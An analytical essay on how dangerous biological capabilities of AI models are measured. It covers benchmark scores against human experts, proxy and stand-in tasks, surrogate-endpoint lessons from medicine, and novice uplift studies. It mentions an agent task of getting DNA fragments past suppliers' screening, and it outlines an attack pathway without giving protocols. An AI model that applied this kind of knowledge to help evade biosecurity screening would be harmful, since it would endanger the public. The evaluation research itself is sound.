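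The Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, draws on what experienced virologists know. Its questions describe problems in complex laboratory work, often with an image, and the designers tried to make the answers impossible to find online. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it targets tacit knowledge relevant to producing animal viruses.

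The format of a test has a large effect on its scores, which may partly explain why specialists averaged only 22.1%. Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy, a private test, has 200 questions with one correct answer and 100 with several. Four models scored 70% to 77% on the first set and 29% to 42% on the second. The sets contain different questions, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a raw percentage means little without a human score on the same questions, which Meta doesn't give for this test.

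The BioKnowledge Proxy follows the five-step procedure most closely. Outside experts identified laboratory workflows for three phases of an attack: acquiring, producing and processing an agent. They then adapted these workflows to less harmful agents with similar properties and wrote questions about practical know-how and failed experiments. For a companion test, the BioProtocol Proxy, experts wrote protocols for 15 low-risk organisms, with variants for other methods and local conditions. This produced 60 full protocols and 400 questions. Because the questions are private, readers outside Meta have to trust that the proxies match the steps of a real attack.

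### Tasks for agents

All of these are written tests. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) instead gave AI agents software tools and three tasks along a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. The agents had to design DNA fragments that fit together, get fragments past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and write code for a laboratory robot that joins fragments. Liu and colleagues withheld the instructions for the second task for safety reasons.

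Most of the best available scores are well above those of human experts:

| Test | Best model score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology questions | 86% | Not given by Meta |
| Virology Capabilities Test, full | 44% | 22% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 41% | 22% |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, one correct answer | 77% | Not given |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several correct answers | 42% | Not given |
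| BioProtocol Proxy | 51% | Not given |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 100% | 33% |
| ABC-Bench, order screening | 78% | 22% |
| ABC-Bench, robot code | 100% | 20% |

The figures for WMDP, text-only virology, BioKnowledge and BioProtocol come from the four models in Meta's report, so stronger models would probably do better. The ABC-Bench figures leave out refusals. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at the screening task, and a fourth refused at least 90%, so their ability to do it is unknown.

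The human scores on ABC-Bench probably understate what experts can do. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave them up to five hours per task. But every task required programming, whereas a biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use dedicated software or work by hand. Some of the biologists lost marks through coding errors, and they all worked from an earlier version of the instructions. A model's score of 100% still shows that it can do the task, but the gap between that and the experts' 33% is a poor estimate of how much the model would help a biologist.

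Liu and colleagues set out seven design principles for tests of this kind. The tasks should:

- measure abilities that could contribute to serious harm, while limiting information hazards;
- test models as agents with tools;
- sample a diverse range of abilities;
- together cover the steps of a pathway;
- have objective, reproducible scoring;
- run quickly on many models;
- include precisely described human baselines.

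These principles conflict. Fast, objective scoring is easiest when the whole task happens on a computer, so it favours the digital steps of a pathway over the physical ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the benchmark's most important limitation is that code can largely solve their tasks.

### Replacing the dangerous part with something harmless

A proxy task in biology can use a harmless substitute as long as the substitute keeps whatever makes the real step difficult. Similarly, you could test whether a burglar can pick the lock on a bank's safe by fitting the same lock to an empty box, since the contents don't affect how hard the lock is to pick. That test wouldn't show whether the burglar could get past the bank's guards.

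Matching a proxy task to a step of a real attack is harder when the task tests knowledge, because a question about a hazardous fact reveals some of the hazardous information. Li and colleagues used three kinds of substitute. A precursor is something a person has to learn before the hazardous knowledge. A neighbour is a less sensitive question on the same topic, close to the boundary of what is safe to publish. A component is one of several parts that a weapon needs.

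A proxy task can test a precursor to the sensitive knowledge, a neighbouring fact, or one component of that knowledge, and each kind of proxy depends on a different assumption. A model that lacks a true precursor should also lack the knowledge that builds on it, so failure on a precursor can support an argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A neighbouring fact supports only a prediction, because a model could know the sensitive fact without knowing its neighbour. A model that knows one component may still lack the others.

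When a test replaces a dangerous organism with a harmless one, the properties the two must share depend on the skill being tested. A test of growing the organism needs a stand-in that grows under similar conditions and fails in similar ways, while a test of checking the product needs one that responds to similar measurements. Whether the stand-in causes disease matters only if it changes how people have to work, which it usually does, because people handling a dangerous organism need protection and containment. A harmless organism is also easier to buy, so the test leaves out the difficulty of obtaining the real one and of keeping the work secret. Meta says only that its stand-ins have similar properties, not which ones, so an outsider can't judge how much the substitution left out.

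DNA itself is easier to replace, because fragments join through largely the same chemistry whatever they encode. Liu and colleagues relied on this when they tested their robot task in a laboratory. A person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high a commercial kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's work surface, ran the code it wrote, and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the harmless DNA correctly in all three experiments. The model did better than in the simulated version, possibly because it hadn't always checked its work in the simulator. Three experiments with a ready-made kit are a small sample, but they show that the digital task measured an ability that carries over to a real laboratory.

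A proxy task can replace a physical experiment with existing data, so nobody has to handle or synthesise any material. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could propose harmful changes to proteins. It scores the proposals with measurements from earlier experiments in which laboratories changed proteins one building block at a time. A model proposes its three best changes without seeing the measurements, and a program then looks up the measured effect of each change, so the score doesn't depend on another AI system's opinion of the design.

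The benchmark has 30 scenarios and 187,695 measurements. For each proposed change, the program calculates a standardised score:

z = (R − μ) / σ

R is the measured effect, with higher values meaning more dangerous, μ is the average effect across all changes in that experiment, and σ is the standard deviation of those effects. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, a change that measures 16 scores 1.5. The program limits scores to between -3 and 3 and gives more weight to the changes in which the model was most confident.

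Across 15 models, 21.4% of the designs fell among the most dangerous tenth of measured changes, compared with 10% for random choices. With specialised biology software and several rounds of revision, the share rose to 23.5%. This increase is small, though Wang and colleagues describe it as a significant amplification of the risk. Their experiment can't show how much of it came from the software, because the results when models revised their answers without the software were too noisy for a reliable comparison.

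The method also has limitations. Wang and colleagues kept a scenario only if suitable measurements existed, so their choice of threats depended partly on the available data. About 84% of the final designs had a real measurement, and software estimated the rest. The measurements are public, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. Each design changes only one building block, whereas a real project might combine several changes that interact. A change that looks dangerous in one laboratory measurement may not be dangerous in a living organism. Wang and colleagues make no claim about living organisms, so their benchmark is best treated as evidence about one design step.

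### Physical skill and equipment

Putting these tests beside the pathway shows where the coverage runs out.

| Part of the pathway | Tests that touch it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent | WMDP | Whether the choice suits a particular actor |
| Designing or altering it | LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, DRYLAB-Bench | Whether the design works in a living organism |
| Obtaining materials | WMDP, ABC-Bench, BioKnowledge Proxy | Dealing with real suppliers and controls |
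| Laboratory production | LAB-Bench, Virology Capabilities Test, Meta's two proxies, ABC-Bench | Most of the work people do by hand |
| Checking and processing the product | WMDP, BioKnowledge Proxy | Carrying it out |
| Release | WMDP, mainly through past attacks | Nearly everything, on purpose |
| Getting a laboratory and keeping it secret | None | Everything |

The two largest gaps are physical skill and access to a laboratory. People who doubt that chatbots make biological attacks much more likely tend to point to these gaps.

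Some tacit knowledge is physical skill that people learn by repeatedly doing the work. A person can read a perfect description of how to handle delicate cells and still kill them. Multiple-choice questions can't test this skill, and nor can studies in which participants only write plans. Ho and Berg accept this objection but think it may be overstated, because virologists don't seem to consider physical know-how much more important than the other obstacles, and not all tacit knowledge is physical. Recognising from a description that a culture has gone wrong, and guessing why, is also hard to learn from a textbook, but a chatbot can provide that help in words. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test should therefore worry people who thought every kind of tacit knowledge was a barrier, though it should worry people less if they had only physical skill in mind.

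Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated tacit-knowledge barriers in general. They think the evidence shows that physical execution is still a substantial obstacle, and that only laboratory trials can settle how large it is. Robots could reduce this obstacle. In the ABC-Bench check, a robot did the precise liquid handling that would otherwise need a trained person, but somebody still had to own the robot, prepare the materials and load the code.

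Ho and Berg quote virology experts who say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. A model can't change that by answering questions. Ho and Berg give two possible replies to this infrastructure objection: quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories, and an attacker might not need one.

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack. They take this as a reason to think one is unlikely, but the same number could support the opposite conclusion if a single person is enough to carry out an attack.

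I think it is more useful to study people just outside the 30,000. A chatbot adds relatively little for people who already have both the skills and a laboratory, and it doesn't provide a laboratory to people who have neither. A trained biologist from a neighbouring field may have a laboratory and good practical skills but lack some specialist knowledge, which is the kind of gap that Chan and colleagues expect AI to bridge. The infrastructure objection mostly doesn't apply to this biologist, so a test of specialist troubleshooting comes much closer to measuring what stops them.

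### Passing every step is different from finishing

Even a set of tasks that covered every step would not show whether anyone could complete the whole sequence. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an actor succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An actor with an excellent score on every task would therefore fail about two times in three.

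The steps of an attack may not be independent, which makes their separate scores even less informative about the whole attack. If 90% of attempts succeed at each of ten steps, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 90%, if the same attempts fail at every step, to zero, if a different 10% fail at each step.

Average scores can hide a step that usually fails. If nine steps each have a 90% success rate and the tenth has a 10% success rate, the average is 82%, but the chance of completing all ten is only about 4%.

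Meta's cyber tests contain an example of this gap. Four models tried to compromise ten practice machines, with detailed information about each target. When a model failed at a step, the evaluators gave it the correct result so it could continue to the next step. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, but none fully compromised a machine.

The calculation can also make an attack look too difficult. If the actor notices each failure and has enough material to retry the step once, the chance of passing each step rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of finishing all ten rises from 35% to about 90%. Recovering from failure may therefore matter more than slightly better first attempts. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring recovery separately, alongside finding information, planning, troubleshooting and physical execution.

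Evaluators can test the sequence by connecting the tasks, so that the output of one becomes the input to the next. Liu and colleagues sketch such a chain, with written questions for the choice of pathogen and agent tasks for three later steps. If every task starts from correct input, a model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. A connected test would expose those mistakes, but it would take longer to run and could be more hazardous to build.

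Evaluators also have to consider that the actor may not need AI for most of the steps. In the example with one weak step, a model that raises the success rate on that step from 10% to 90% increases the chance of finishing from about 4% to 35%. If the step had started at 80%, raising it to 90% would increase the chance of finishing only from 31% to 35%. The model would get the same score on the proxy task in both cases, but it would be far more dangerous when used by an actor who started at 10%.

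## Testing whether a proxy predicts its target

Even a carefully chosen set of tasks may not predict whether anyone could cause the harm. Testing whether it does takes predictive evidence, which requires results on the target that nobody can safely collect.

*Measurement Without Validity* divides the validity of a test for AI agents into separate terms for the tasks, the simulation and the scoring. The simulation term is an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of results agree) between simulated and real outcomes. An airline could calculate it for a booking assistant by comparing simulated customers with real ones, but nobody can calculate it for growing a pandemic virus.

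### Validating on the closest safe target

When the target task is too dangerous to test directly, researchers usually validate the proxy on the closest safe task and then extrapolate. For example, they could give novices a written troubleshooting test and then a harmless laboratory workflow. If the test scores predict who completes the workflow, the researchers might infer that the scores would also predict who could grow a dangerous virus.

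This inference assumes that whatever makes the test predict performance on the harmless work also makes it predict performance on the dangerous work. It also assumes that the test will remain predictive for later models and for real attackers, who differ from study participants.

A strong result on the safe target does less to support these assumptions than one might expect. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from -1 to 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. Suppose the written test has a correlation of r₁ with the harmless workflow, and the workflow has a correlation of r₂ with the dangerous task. The correlation between the written test and the dangerous task can then be anywhere in this range:

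r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.7, the correlation between the written test and the dangerous task could be anywhere from -0.02 to 1, so the test might not predict the task at all. If both are 0.9, the range is 0.62 to 1. Researchers can measure r₁ but have to assume a value for r₂.

### Drugs that improved the wrong measure

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as survival, because they can be measured sooner. Unlike AI evaluators, these researchers can often measure the real outcome later, so they have learned how surrogates can fail to predict it.

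The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known example of a surrogate measure failing. It tested whether using drugs to suppress extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) explains that the investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure.

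Journal Watch reports the final results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the investigators did not know the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

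A developer can make a similar mistake when trying to make a model safer. Suppose a developer removes some virology knowledge from a model, and its score on a multiple-choice virology test falls from 80% to 30%. The developer has changed the surrogate, but a novice might still get all the help they need, because they can look up the missing facts and ask the model to diagnose their mistakes.

A model could improve people's performance on the proxy while worsening it on the target. For example, a fluent chatbot might help novices write better plans and so score higher on a planning test, but its confident errors might make them more likely to ruin the experiment.

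### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate would have to do to replace the true outcome. In his definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns this into four conditions:

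1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the true outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. In the virus example, the treatment is access to a chatbot, the surrogate is success at the harmless workflow, and the outcome is success with the dangerous virus. The condition would hold if novices who did equally well at the workflow had the same chance of success with the virus, whether or not they had the chatbot. It would fail if the chatbot also helped novices obtain materials, which the workflow leaves out.

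Prentice's criteria have problems even in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls them conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* says that a surrogate can meet them without any causal link between the two treatment effects, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. A small study can also meet the fourth condition simply because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect.

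Three of the four conditions require data on the true outcome, which AI evaluators don't have, so they can test only the second. For the fourth, they can still ask domain experts whether the model could help an attacker in any way that the proxy would not measure. Each plausible way the experts identify is a reason to add a task.

### Predicting across people and predicting across models

A surrogate can predict very well which patients will survive and still be useless for predicting which treatments will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery. Some have no invasive cancer left in the tissue that surgeons remove, which doctors call a pathological complete response.

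An analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients found that patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events, such as relapse or death, of patients without one (hazard ratio 0.44). But across trials, how much a treatment raised the complete response rate was almost no help in predicting how much it would reduce those events (R² = 0.03).

Other surrogates pass both tests. In eight trials of a drug treatment for another group of breast cancer patients, survival without a recurrence correlated with overall survival at 0.90 across patients, and the R² across trials was 0.85.

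Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why the two kinds of prediction can come apart, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

- **Shared causes.** Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whatever treatment they receive. Similarly, careful people may do well at both the harmless workflow and a harder one, with or without a chatbot.
- **Effects that bypass the surrogate.** A drug can shrink tumours and also have fatal side effects. A chatbot can help with steps that the proxy doesn't include.
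- **Reactions to the surrogate.** Doctors may give stronger treatment to patients who respond poorly, which evens out their survival. Developers may put stronger safeguards on models with high scores, so the highest-scoring models may not be the most dangerous ones in public use.

To make a release decision, a developer needs to compare across treatments, to learn whether models that raise proxy scores more would also raise success at the target more. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains that medical researchers test this by plotting each trial as one point, with the effect on the surrogate on one axis and the effect on the true outcome on the other. A study of one AI model gives only one point, however many people take part.

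There is very little data for testing whether an AI proxy task predicts its target. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published assessments of whether models help people with harmful tasks. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, have uplift ratios (assisted score divided by unassisted score) for both drafting plans to acquire bioweapons and a task about reconstructing a virus. Opus 4 had higher ratios than Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks (2.5 versus 1.5 for the plans and 1.82 versus 1.32 for the virus). That is encouraging, but two models are too few to show that results on one task predict results on the other.

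The measurements are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 for acquisition plans, while a later Anthropic study reported 1.5 for the same model. If the ratio for one model can change that much between studies, a weak correlation between two tasks might only reflect poor measurement.

Medical standards for these correlations are high. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, Germany's health technology assessors accept a surrogate only if the lower confidence limit of the correlation across trials is above 0.85. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reports that the published schemes it reviewed all require at least 0.6. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the German cut-offs arbitrary, so AI evaluators should not adopt them without justification, but they show what regulators in another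 field expect.

Even a proxy that correlates very strongly with its target can become less predictive when conditions change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time patients lived without their disease getting worse was once an almost perfect surrogate for overall survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials, from a period when doctors had more treatments to offer once the disease had worsened, found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate can also fail for a drug with a new mechanism. Similarly, a proxy that is predictive for chatbots that answer questions may not be predictive for agents that order materials and control laboratory robots.

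### Licensing a drug on animal evidence

The closest regulatory precedent is for drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers can't infect volunteers with anthrax to see whether a drug saves them, so the US Food and Drug Administration's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002), usually known as the Animal Rule, lets the agency approve such a drug on animal evidence of effectiveness. The rule applies when human trials would be unethical and field studies are not feasible. Companies still have to test the drug's safety in people.

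The rule has four conditions, and an AI proxy could meet some of them.

| Condition for a drug | Counterpart for an AI proxy | Could evaluators meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the drug prevents it | Knowing why novices fail and how the model gets them past the failure | Partly, because experts disagree about what stops novices |
| The effect appears in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, or in one very well-characterised species | Similar uplift on several different harmless tasks | Yes, though each task needs its own study |
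| The outcome in animals clearly relates to the benefit in humans, usually survival | Measuring whether people made the product | Yes in laboratory trials, but not with written tests |
| Data from animals and humans make it possible to choose an effective human dose | Knowing how much help an attacker would get, including the model version, tools, time and safeguards | Partly, because attackers may use a model in unexpected ways |

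The first condition is unusual because a company that has shown in human trials that its drug works doesn't ordinarily have to explain why. FDA pointed out that quinine and the smallpox vaccine came before the germ theory of disease. Under the Animal Rule, FDA asks for a mechanism because understanding it is part of the reason to believe that an animal result will carry over to people.

AI evaluators have the same reason to study mechanisms. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend finding out whether a model helps by supplying missing information, speeding up work, or suggesting approaches that people wouldn't have considered. If novices succeeded at the harmless task because the model recognised contaminated cultures in their photographs, experts could judge whether the same help would work with the dangerous virus. An uplift ratio of 2.5 alone would give them much less evidence for that judgement.

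The second condition differs in purpose from ordinary replication. The FDA explained that repeating an experiment in one species makes the result more credible for that species, whereas testing a second species makes it more likely that the result applies to humans. Similarly, doubling the number of novices in one harmless workflow gives a more precise result for that workflow, but adding a second workflow, with a different organism and different ways to fail, gives better evidence about the virus.

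For the fourth condition, drug companies can measure something safely in both animals and humans. In August 2000, before the rule existed, FDA approved ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax. Part of the evidence came from measuring the drug in human blood, which didn't require infecting anyone. It reached concentrations at or above those associated with better survival in infected animals.

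The accuracy of a model's advice could play a similar role in AI evaluation. Cleared experts could privately grade the model's answers about the harmless workflow and the dangerous one, without anyone carrying out the dangerous work. If the advice were much worse for the dangerous virus, the harmless study would probably overstate the risk. If it were equally good, evaluators could rule out one important difference between proxy and target, although the answers would be an information hazard.

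The analogy has a serious limitation. The Animal Rule relies on a positive result, inferring that a drug that worked in animals will probably work in humans. Developers who want to show that a model is safe must rely on a negative result, inferring that a model that did not help much with the proxy would not help much with the target. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a wrong approval under the rule can leave patients with a drug that doesn't work, whereas false reassurance about an AI model could contribute to an attack.

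The FDA also accepts that its approval may be wrong. Companies must plan how they would study the drug if an emergency made human data available, and must tell patients that only animal studies support its effectiveness. AI developers could likewise plan what they would examine after a real attempt at misuse, and state that their conclusion depends on substitute tasks.

### What happened when human data arrived

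The FDA approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat under the Animal Rule for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. The European Medicines Agency also authorised it for mpox, a related disease, using animal evidence because there were too few human cases to study. Mpox outbreaks later made human trials possible, and these tested whether the animal results predicted the drug's effect in people.

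*Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* describes four randomised trials of tecovirimat, including one with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The drug did not make patients' lesions clear up faster in any of them. EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA* reports that the agency's committee for human medicines recommended on 26 March 2026 that doctors stop using the drug for mpox.

The animal results may still have been correct for the conditions tested. In monkeys, 83% survived if treatment began four days after infection, 50% survived if it began after six days, and none survived without it. The human patients started treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms began, which is even longer after infection than in the monkeys.

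*Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* (Rössler, Aid and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 32 monkeys in four groups of eight. Starting treatment two or five days after infection reduced the number of skin lesions, but starting at nine days had little effect. The drug did not change how long the lesions took to heal in any group, so the human trials may also have measured the wrong thing.

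This explanation is plausible, but SIGA funded the study, its employees helped design and analyse it, and the staff who counted lesions knew which animals had received the drug. A human trial of early treatment would be better evidence.

The timing problem can also arise in AI evaluations. A study might give novices a chatbot on the first day, whereas a real attacker would turn to one only after weeks of failed attempts. The novices and the attacker could get very different amounts of help from the same model on the same work.

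EMA kept the drug's approval for smallpox, reasoning that smallpox takes a different course from mpox and that the mpox trials might not show how well the animal results carry over to other diseases. This is defensible because no human data exist on treating smallpox with this drug. But it means EMA still relies on animal evidence that nobody can check in smallpox patients, even though similar evidence failed to predict the results of the mpox trials.

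An AI developer could defend any failed proxy by saying that the dangerous task differs from the safe one that researchers used for validation. To prevent this, before a validation study begins, evaluators should write down which results would make them abandon the proxy.

### A formula for choosing proxies

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a method that uses the features of two tasks to estimate whether one will predict the other. They present it as an example for others to develop, and say that experts and experiments should settle the details.

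Each task receives a rating from 0 to 1 on 18 features:

- four cognitive features, such as complexity and the expertise required;
- six areas of knowledge, such as programming, chemistry and biology;
- four kinds of resource, such as tools and coordination;
- four risk features, namely how detectable, reversible, scalable and immediate the effects are.

A formula then combines the two sets of ratings into a similarity score, S. If pᵢ is the proxy's rating on feature i, tᵢ is the target's rating and wᵢ is the weight of that feature, the printed formula is:

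S = Σwᵢpᵢtᵢ / (|Σwᵢpᵢ| × |Σwᵢtᵢ|)

Researchers would next measure the uplift ratio on both tasks for many pairs of proxy and target, calculate S for each pair, and check whether the uplift on one correlates with the uplift on the other. A pair counts as valid if its correlation is at least 0.25. Finally, a logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, gives the chance that a pair with a given similarity is valid:

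P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

In the worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is writing a plan to acquire dual-use biological materials. Vaccaro and colleagues give S as 0.78 and set β₀ to 0.75 and β₁ to 1.59. The sum β₀ + β₁S is then 1.99, which gives a probability of 0.88.

Vaccaro and colleagues chose the coefficients for illustration, so the 88% probability that the proxy is valid is not based on validation data. They say that researchers would have to estimate the coefficients from real pairs of tasks. With the illustrative coefficients, a proxy with zero similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and identical ratings would raise this only to about 91% if the maximum value of S were 1.

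### Checking the formula

The similarity score has a more basic fault, because it depends on the scale of the weights. Each weight appears once in the top half of the formula and twice in the bottom half, so doubling every weight halves S, even though the features keep the same relative importance. The paper refers to a set of biosecurity weights but doesn't print them, so readers can't reproduce the score of 0.78. Applying other choices to the same ratings gives very different scores:

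| Calculation | Similarity | Chance of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Score given in the paper | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Printed formula, every weight 1 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Printed formula, every weight 1/18 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary cosine similarity, all 18 features | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary cosine similarity, without the risk features | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary cosine similarity, risk features only | 0.65 | 0.86 |

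Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size, so multiplying all the weights by the same amount doesn't change it. Replacing the printed formula with a weighted cosine would therefore fix the scaling fault.

It wouldn't settle which features should count. The two tasks in the example differ most on the four risk features, such as potential scale, where the proxy scores 0.2 and the target scores 0.8. Every safe proxy will differ from its target in this way, because evaluators choose it for being safe. The difference matters if it changes how hard the task is. The number of people a virus could kill may have little effect on how hard it is to grow, but the need to avoid detection could affect every step of the work.

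Without the risk features, the two tasks have almost identical features, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The remaining features are too general to show that designing a laboratory protocol and obtaining restricted materials are quite different activities, and that someone could easily be good at only one of them. A virologist asked to compare the two tasks would probably notice the difference at once.

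The required correlation is also unclear. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an R² above 0.25, which means a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, they require a correlation of only 0.25, at which the proxy would account for about 6% of the variation in the target (R² ≈ 0.06).

Suppose an evaluator compares two models and guesses that the one with more uplift on the proxy also has more uplift on the target. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. If the results follow bell curves, the evaluator's guess would be right about 58% of the time when the correlation between proxy and target uplift is 0.25, 67% when it is 0.5, and 82% when it is 0.85.

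A correlation of 0.25 is also hard to detect. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.45 to 0.76. Researchers would need about 62 models to show that the correlation was above zero. The protocol also calls individual pairs valid or invalid, even though it calculates only one correlation across all the pairs. Testing a single pair with a single model gives one data point, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Researchers would have to test every pair with many models, and laboratory trials are too slow and expensive for that.

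The largest obstacle is the protocol's first step, which requires researchers to measure uplift on the target itself. They can do this in the worked example because the target is a written plan, and companies already run such tests. But a written plan is only a proxy for an attack. For a target that nobody can test, researchers would have to estimate the relationship between similarity and validity from safe proxy-target pairs and assume that it also holds for dangerous ones. The proposal is therefore more useful for making evaluators list the differences between a proxy and its target than for calculating a probability.

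### Models that improve at everything

A proxy can also correlate strongly with its target across models because newer AI models tend to be better at many unrelated things. If each new model from a company were better than the last at both translating poetry and diagnosing failed experiments, poetry scores would predict very well how much each model helps in the laboratory, although translating poetry has nothing to do with growing a virus.

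General ability is a shared cause here, as mild disease was in the earlier example. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an analysis showing that scores on AI safety benchmarks often rise with general capability. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task partly by its correlation with the target capability, and many irrelevant tasks would meet that part of the definition because of general ability.

Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring general ability separately. If P is the proxy score, T is the target result and G is general ability, the partial correlation estimates how closely P and T are related among models with the same G:

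r(PT·G) = (r(PT) − r(PG) × r(TG)) / √((1 − r(PG)²)(1 − r(TG)²))

Suppose the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. The partial correlation between proxy and target, controlling for general ability, is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.21. The proxy seemed to account for 72% of the variation in the target, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation that general ability leaves unexplained. This calculation requires a good measure of general ability and more models than most studies include, so the result will often be uncertain.

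A proxy with this confound can still be useful. If general ability keeps driving performance on both the proxy and the target, the proxy will still predict the target reasonably well for the next ordinary model. But it may do no better than a general test of reasoning, and it may fail for unusual models. For example, a small model trained heavily on biology could be much more dangerous than its general ability suggests.

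The same problem affects a shortcut that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for keeping up with new models. They would use past studies to fit an equation that predicts uplift from several public benchmarks, and run new human trials mainly as spot checks or when predicted uplift is high. If the benchmarks rise together, the equation can fit past models well without revealing which benchmark matters. Its forecast could then be badly wrong for the first model that is strong on some benchmarks and weak on others.

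A controlled experiment would separate a specific skill from general ability more convincingly. Researchers could make two copies of one model, train the first on troubleshooting harmless laboratory work, and train the second on the same amount of unrelated material. They would then give both copies the written test and randomly assign novices to use one or the other in a harmless laboratory trial. If the first copy scored higher and its users also did better in the trial, general ability would be an unlikely explanation. Each such experiment would add one point to the plot of effects on the proxy against effects on the target.

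## Written biology tests compared with laboratory trials

Two studies from February 2026 are probably the closest anyone has come to checking written biology tests against laboratory work. Both compared novices who used AI models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. AI more than tripled the novices' accuracy on written and computer-based tasks. In a laboratory, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

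Earlier trials were mostly written exercises. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published one in January 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as studies of planning and information retrieval. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

### Written and computer-based tasks

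*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered the written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the long computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. People with AI could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

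The tasks came from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight. These four results show how much the benefit varied:

| Task | Time limit | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
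| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 5 hours | 77.8% | 16.7% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 53.4% | 58.2% | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" overall, and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift ratio of about 3.5. The effect is still large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

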